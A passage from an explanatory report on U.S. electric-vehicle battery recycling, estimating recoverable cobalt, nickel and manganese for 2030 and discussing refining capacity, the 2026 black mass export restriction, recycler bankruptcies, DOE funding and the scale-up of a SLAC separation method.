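| LFP | 583 kg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Tens of pounds" is therefore too low for a full-size NMC pack, which holds well over 100 pounds of the three metals. The phrase fits a plug-in hybrid better, since a 15-kilowatt-hour pack with an NMC622 cathode contains about 28 pounds.

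The 84-kilowatt-hour figure is only a rough guide. Iyer and Kelly list it for cars with ranges from 150 to 400 miles, which cannot all need the same size of battery. Many older cars have smaller packs. At 60 kilowatt-hours, an NMC622 pack would hold about 113 pounds of the three metals.

A worn battery stores less energy but still contains the same amount of metal, as JB Straubel, the founder of Redwood Materials, points out in an interview with Blum (2025), *Tesla cofounder leads U.S. ‘urban mines’ to compete with China*.

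### How many batteries will retire?

Forecasts of how many batteries will be retired differ widely. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2023) expects 1.2 million electric-vehicle batteries to reach end of life worldwide in 2030 and 14 million in 2040. S&P Global (2026) forecasts about 330 gigawatt-hours of retired batteries in 2030, up from 45.5 in 2025. At 84 kilowatt-hours per pack, 330 gigawatt-hours would be 3.9 million packs, more than three times ICCT's number, although S&P Global may be counting other kinds of battery too.

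The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Strengthening the US EV Battery Recycling Industry to Onshore Critical Material Supply* gives an older forecast of 341,000 "EV-equivalent" batteries available for recycling in the United States by 2030. This unit expresses batteries of different sizes as a number of car packs.

The numbers are low because batteries last a long time. S&P Global puts their life at 7 to 12 years, so most packs that retire in 2030 will come from cars sold between 2018 and 2023.

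In a growing market, this delay limits what even perfect recycling can supply. If sales rose by 20 percent a year and every battery lasted 12 years, sales would be 8.9 times as high as when today's retiring batteries were sold. Recovering all the metal in those batteries would supply only about 11 percent of the metal needed for new ones. If the market stopped growing, the share would climb toward 100 percent.

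Reuse delays the recovery of cobalt further. A pack that no longer suits a car may still store solar power for years, and ICCT considers a scenario in which half of retired vehicle batteries are reused this way. In the same invented market, another ten years of use would cut the recycled share from 11 percent to about 2 percent. Reuse is still worthwhile because it avoids the need to make a new battery for storage.

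### An estimate for 2030

The annual supply of a metal is the number of packs retired, times the metal in each pack, times the share collected for recycling, times the yield. Published figures give a low and a high case:

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Packs retired | 72,000 | 341,000 |
| Share with an NMC622 cathode | 85% | 100% |
| Share collected for recycling | 50% | 99% |
| Yield | 70% | 95% |

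In the low case, the number of packs is 6 percent of ICCT's world total. Fastmarkets' *Expansions in US Li-battery recycling capacity raise concerns over feedstock* puts the U.S. share of the world's battery scrap at 6 to 11 percent in the years to 2034. The low case also assumes that 15 percent of packs are LFP, the U.S. share in 2023 according to Sucden Financial's *EV & Battery Materials Outlook*, and that half of the packs are reused before they are recycled. The 70 percent yield in the low case is Davis and Demopoulos's estimate for Umicore's smelting process.

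The high collection rate and yield come from RMI, an energy research group that calls its recycling assumptions optimistic. RMI's 95 percent yield is for cobalt and nickel, but the estimate also applies it to manganese.

| | Low case | High case | Share of 2025 U.S. consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 310 tons | 4,700 tons | 3% to 49% |
| Nickel | 930 tons | 14,000 tons | 0.4% to 6% |
| Manganese | 290 tons | 4,400 tons | 0.05% to 0.7% |

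The upper cobalt estimate is almost certainly too high, because it is calculated as if every retired battery were a large NMC622 pack. If all the batteries were 60-kilowatt-hour NCA packs, the same collection rate and yield would give about 2,400 tons of cobalt, a quarter of consumption. That would still be eight times what U.S. mines produced in 2025.

By contrast, steelmaking uses so much manganese that spent batteries cannot noticeably add to the total supply. They could still matter to the much smaller supply of battery-grade manganese sulfate, nearly all of which comes from China.

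Factory scrap, the trimmings and faulty cells that battery plants throw away, would add to these amounts. Recyclers like it because it is fresh and its composition is known. EV inFocus' *US battery recycling future-proofed for decades to come* cites a McKinsey projection of 795,000 tons of scrap a year by 2030, alongside 1.054 million tons of retired batteries. These are evidently world totals, because 341,000 packs would weigh only about 150,000 tons. If the proportions are the same in the United States, scrap would raise the estimate by about three-quarters.

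But scrap is metal a factory has just bought. Recycling it reduces how much metal the factory needs to buy without bringing any older metal back into use, and the supply of scrap shrinks as the factory wastes less.

### What share of demand could recycling meet?

ICCT projects that efficient recycling of vehicle batteries could reduce the world's combined need for newly mined lithium, cobalt, nickel and manganese by 3 percent in 2030, 11 percent in 2040 and 28 percent in 2050.

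ICCT's estimates are far lower than the high estimate for American cobalt because ICCT compares recycled metal with future demand, which includes all the new batteries. The high estimate compares it with U.S. consumption in 2025, when most cobalt and nickel went into alloys. U.S. consumption could grow quickly if more battery factories open. Making 100 gigawatt-hours of NMC622 packs a year would take about 17,000 tons of cobalt, nearly twice what the country used in 2025.

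ICCT's *Electrifying road transport with less mining* (2024) includes policies that lead to smaller batteries among the ways to reduce U.S. demand for battery metals. Smaller batteries would also leave less metal to recycle a decade later.

### Yield or collection?

The four factors multiply, so a 10 percent increase in any one of them raises the supply by 10 percent. But some have more room to grow than others. A plant that already recovers 90 percent of its cobalt can recover at most 11 percent more, while a country that recycles half its retired batteries could double the amount it recycles.

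Take 341,000 NMC622 packs, with 50 percent collected and a yield of 90 percent, and change one factor at a time:

| | Collection | Yield | Cobalt recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 90% | 2,240 tons |
| Better yield only | 50% | 99% | 2,460 tons |
| Better collection only | 90% | 90% | 4,020 tons |

The better yield adds 220 tons and the better collection adds about 1,800, eight times as much. Yield matters more where the existing process is poor. Raising it from 70 to 95 percent, roughly the difference between Umicore's estimated yield and that of a good leaching plant, would increase the cobalt recovered by 36 percent.

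SLAC has set a target for purity, but this calculation does not include purity. Purity affects supply only indirectly, by determining whether a refiner or cathode maker will buy the product and how much further refining it needs.

### Fewer batteries with cobalt

The mix of cathodes in spent batteries could change the cobalt supply more than any improvement in separation chemistry. A million retired packs would contain about 14,600 tons of cobalt if they were all NMC622, 6,500 tons if they were all NMC811, and 3,200 tons if half were NMC811 and half LFP. A recycler would need about four and a half times as many packs from the NMC811 and LFP mix to get as much cobalt as from NMC622 packs.

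The mix of battery chemistries is already changing. Sucden Financial reported in 2023 that LFP had passed 40 percent of the world market. Ford and General Motors have since announced plans for manganese-rich batteries, and Stellantis is moving away from high-nickel ones, according to Electronic Design's *So...NMC Battery Chemistry is No Longer Gonna Fly* (2025).

The batteries that retire in 2030 are already on the road, so the change will mostly affect supply in the later 2030s and the 2040s. Replacing NMC622 with NMC811 more than halves the cobalt in a pack but adds about 8 kilograms of nickel. Manganese-rich batteries will give recyclers more manganese, the cheapest of the three metals.

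Recyclers also have to do the same work to collect and shred each LFP pack, but they get no cobalt or nickel to sell. A separation method that depends on cobalt for its income would become less useful over time, though less so if it also recovered lithium.

### Enough shredders, too few refineries

*Battery 'retirement tide' nears* (Staub, 2025) cites a report that put North American recycling capacity at 144,000 tons of batteries a year, with more than 300,000 tons of additional U.S. capacity on the way. ICCT had earlier found that announced plants would bring U.S. capacity to about 652,000 tons by 2030, enough for 1.3 million car batteries. That is nearly four times the 341,000 batteries in the Center on Global Energy Policy's forecast, so on paper the country was heading for too many recycling plants.

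Most of this capacity, however, is for shredding. Li-Bridge (2024), a U.S. battery-industry alliance, found that the country did not have production-level capacity at every step from collection to battery-grade material. Canary Media's *Fire, delays, and financial woes* places the gap between making black mass and making new cathode material, where separation is one of the missing steps.

Dunn (2026), in *An Export Ban Isn’t Enough to Increase Domestic EV Battery Recycling*, estimates that North America can refine about 7,000 metric tons of black mass a year but has 65,000 tons to process, so it has capacity for only 11 percent of the material. In RMI's optimistic case, recycling capacity is 95 percent.

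The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Dunn works, gave a more optimistic assessment in August. In *North American Battery Recycling Capacity Will Need to Expand* (2026), it described existing and planned plants as sufficient through 2030 but said substantial expansion might be needed by 2035. The two assessments are consistent if the planned refineries open on time, since Dunn expects refining capacity to catch up with the supply of black mass in about 2030.

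Redwood's size makes Dunn's estimate harder to interpret. Blum reports that the company handles roughly 90 percent of North America's lithium-ion battery recycling, equivalent to 250,000 car batteries a year. If those were NMC622 packs like the one above, they would contain about 49,000 tons of cathode and graphite powder, seven times Dunn's figure for the continent's refining capacity. Redwood may refine only part of what it takes in. Dunn may also have left out much of Redwood's capacity because the company, according to Fastmarkets, mostly processes whole batteries and factory scrap instead of buying black mass. Dunn warns that companies do not publish their refining capacities and that some of the numbers are estimates. If Redwood refines most of what it receives, the shortage is much less severe than the 11 percent figure suggests, but it remains serious for companies that only shred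 batteries.

Some batteries are also easier to collect than others. Straubel told Blum that car batteries are relatively easy to get because they are too large to throw in the garbage and usually pass between businesses. Phones and other small devices often end up in landfills. This wastes cobalt in particular, because many of their batteries have lithium cobalt oxide cathodes, which are about 60 percent cobalt by weight.

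### Keeping black mass at home

With so few buyers at home, American companies sell black mass abroad. S&P Global's *China black mass market muted on US export restrictions* (2026) puts U.S. exports at 100,667 metric tons in 2025, up 48.7 percent from 2024. That is more than Dunn's estimate of the black mass available in all of North America in 2026. One likely reason is that trade statistics do not count black mass separately. The new export rule identifies it by three trade codes, listed in Steptoe's *BIS Issues Temporary Export Allocation Requirements for Black Mass and Tungsten Scrap* (2026), that also cover other battery waste.

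The Commerce Department restricted exports of black mass for one year from 27 August 2026. Companies must sell their black mass in the United States unless the department grants an exception, for example because of undue hardship or because the refined metal will return to the country. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New U.S. Restrictions on Export of Black Mass from Recycling Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026), virtually all of the world's refining capacity is in Asia. The law firm argues that without exceptions, companies would have no way to recover the metals fully for the foreseeable future.

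American Battery Technology Company received an early exception and may now export up to $100 million of black mass. The company argued that U.S. battery collection and shredding had grown faster than refining (Quinn, 2026, *American Battery granted export license for $100M in black mass*).

Dunn thinks a one-year ban is too short to attract investors, since a new refinery could not open before it expires. Companies that find no American refiner and get no exception can store the powder or send it to a hazardous-waste landfill. Dunn would prefer a ban that starts several years from now, along with rules requiring companies to recycle batteries and recover a high share of the metal, neither of which federal law requires.

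### Why recyclers have struggled

Two large U.S. recyclers went bankrupt, Li-Cycle in May 2025 and Ascend Elements in April 2026. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Why is the US battery recycling market struggling?* reports that Ascend had raised over $1.1 billion and attributes its trouble to a slower electric-car market and the loss of federal money.

The problems Ascend cited in court had little to do with chemistry. Its chief executive, Linh Austin, listed construction delays, cost overruns, a contractor dispute and volatile mineral prices, according to AJC's *Battery recycler with plant east of Atlanta files for bankruptcy* (2026). The company's plant in Covington, Georgia, could not increase production as planned because its utility connection needed an upgrade. DOE had also canceled a $311 million grant for a plant in Kentucky after paying $207 million of it. ElevenFlo (2026) reports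 that work there stopped when the plant was 60 percent complete.

The Georgia plant now has a new owner. R3 Lithium opened a recycling facility there in September, according to Goodlede's *New battery recycler opens in Georgia, strengthening US EV supply chain*. Equipment can therefore stay in the industry even when a bankruptcy ruins investors.

Fastmarkets' *US battery recyclers remain under pressure* reports that recyclers at a June 2025 conference complained of low metal prices and of too many shredders competing for the same batteries, which made feedstock expensive. It also quotes David Klanecky, head of the recycler Cirba Solutions, as saying that China builds good plants very cheaply and that 70 percent of its refining capacity was idle. A new American refinery would have to compete with existing Chinese plants that have unused capacity.

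### Would a better recipe make plants viable?

These troubles support an objection to SLAC's project. If American recycling is short of batteries, refineries and good prices, a better way to separate cobalt from nickel would not address what limits the industry. Conventional methods can already separate the two metals, and Chinese refiners do it profitably enough to buy American black mass.

The best reply is about money. S&P Global reports that in August 2026 buyers in China paid 74 percent of the value of battery-grade salts for the lithium, cobalt and nickel in black mass. A refiner that paid this rate would spend $74 on black mass containing $100 worth of metal. Three invented cases show what remains for reagents, energy, wages, waste disposal and the plant itself:

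| | Sales | Left after buying the black mass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% yield | $95 | $21 |
| 99% yield | $99 | $25 |
| 95% yield, and prices fall 20% before the sale | $76 | $2 |

Raising the yield by four points leaves the refiner with 19 percent more to cover its costs. Saving $4 on acid, base and waste disposal would help just as much. Either could keep a plant open if it is close to breaking even, so supply could grow by much more than the four extra points of yield.

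This argument is limited because, as the last row shows, an ordinary fall in metal prices can cost a refiner several times what better chemistry saves. Refiners can reduce this risk by agreeing to buy and sell at linked prices, but not by improving separation.

Cheaper refining could also improve collection. A refiner with lower costs can pay more for black mass, which lets shredders pay more for old batteries and makes it worthwhile to transport some that weren't worth moving before. Dunn describes the reverse case, in which recyclers could recover graphite but generally don't because it sells for too little. Yield and collection are therefore less independent than they appear in the calculation above.

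The share of the saving that would stay in the United States is less certain. If several refiners adopted the new method and competed for black mass, much of the gain would go to their suppliers. Chinese refiners could also use a published recipe. Labor and waste disposal probably cost more in the United States, so a method that mainly saved on those would help American plants more than one that saved the same amount of acid everywhere.

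At least one company, Nth Cycle, already uses a different kind of separation, extracting metals from black mass with electricity. It has a facility in Ohio and plans a refinery in the Southeast. It also intends to list on the stock market by the end of 2026, according to Quinn (2026), in *Nth Cycle prepares to go public as US critical minerals policy shifts*. In September it announced a preliminary supply and sales agreement with Glencore that it values at more than $1 billion over ten years. Nordqvist (2026), in *Old EV batteries are becoming a source of critical minerals*, comments that profit will depend on both finding suitable feedstock and controlling the cost of recovery. Better separation can help control that cost, but it can't help companies find feedstock.

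### Where DOE's money goes

DOE is also paying for refineries directly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Funding Notice* opened the $500 million round in March 2026, and Plant Services lists the amounts for the seven winners. Three of them bear on cobalt, nickel or manganese:

- Nth Cycle will receive $100 million for its black mass refinery.
- Jervois will receive $100 million for a refinery that will make battery-grade cobalt sulfate with proven technology.
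- Princeton NuEnergy will receive $50 million for a demonstration plant in Georgia that will repair nickel-containing cathode material from factory scrap.

The other $250 million will go to lithium extraction, electrolyte ingredients, lithium-metal films and silicon anodes. Only $150 million of the total is for recycling, and most of that is for one plant.

Federal support has also been unpredictable. *American Battery announces reinstated $57M grant from DOE* (Quinn, 2026) reports that DOE canceled a $57 million grant to American Battery Technology Company in 2025 and restored it in 2026 after an appeal. The grant supports a $115 million lithium refinery, so for months the company didn't know whether half of the cost was covered.

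### From beakers to a plant

If SLAC's agents find a promising recipe, the first obstacle to using it will be scale. A plant that refined 7,000 tons of black mass a year would process about 19 tons a day. It would need about 190,000 liters of solution daily at 100 grams of black mass per liter, or about 580,000 liters at 33 grams per liter, the concentration used in one of the high-yield laboratory tests. A recipe that works only in dilute solution may therefore be too expensive, even if it yields a very pure product.

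Reactions also behave differently in large tanks. A tank ten times as wide and tall as a beaker holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall, so each liter has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat. Dissolving cathode powder with acid and peroxide releases heat and oxygen, and engineers have to remove both. Large tanks also mix more slowly. When an operator adds base, the pH near the inlet can rise far above the average, and nickel that should stay dissolved may precipitate there.

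Chemists usually start each test with fresh liquids, so they would not see the copper buildup that can occur when a plant reuses its liquids. If each pass adds one unit of copper to a recycled solution and the plant removes 10 percent of the copper present, the copper will build up to ten units.

Engineers look for such problems in a pilot plant, a small version that runs continuously. A convincing pilot would have to run for weeks on black mass from several suppliers, reusing its liquids many times. It would also have to deal with the waste. Dunn notes that batteries contain PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals linked to cancer and liver disease, which a recycling plant can release into air, water or its products.

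An investor would not have reliable figures for yield, reagent use and cost until then. Cathode makers would want to test sample batches before signing contracts, and the owner would still need permits, a site, a power supply and a long-term source of feedstock. Costs rise steeply as the work scales up. Princeton NuEnergy's $50 million grant for one demonstration plant is at least 67 times SLAC's award.

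A plant takes time to build even when the process is ready. Dorothea Soule, an adviser to the recycler Momentum Technologies, told the 2025 conference that building one takes 18 months to two years in the best case. Ascend's Kentucky plant was due to open in early 2025 and was still unfinished when the company went bankrupt more than a year later.

Even if SLAC finished its trial in the spring of 2027, won a three-year Phase II award soon afterward and found a company ready to build as soon as the award ended, a plant using the new method could hardly open before 2032. It could still be useful, because North American recyclers may need much more capacity by 2035, but some of the batteries it received would be LFP packs.
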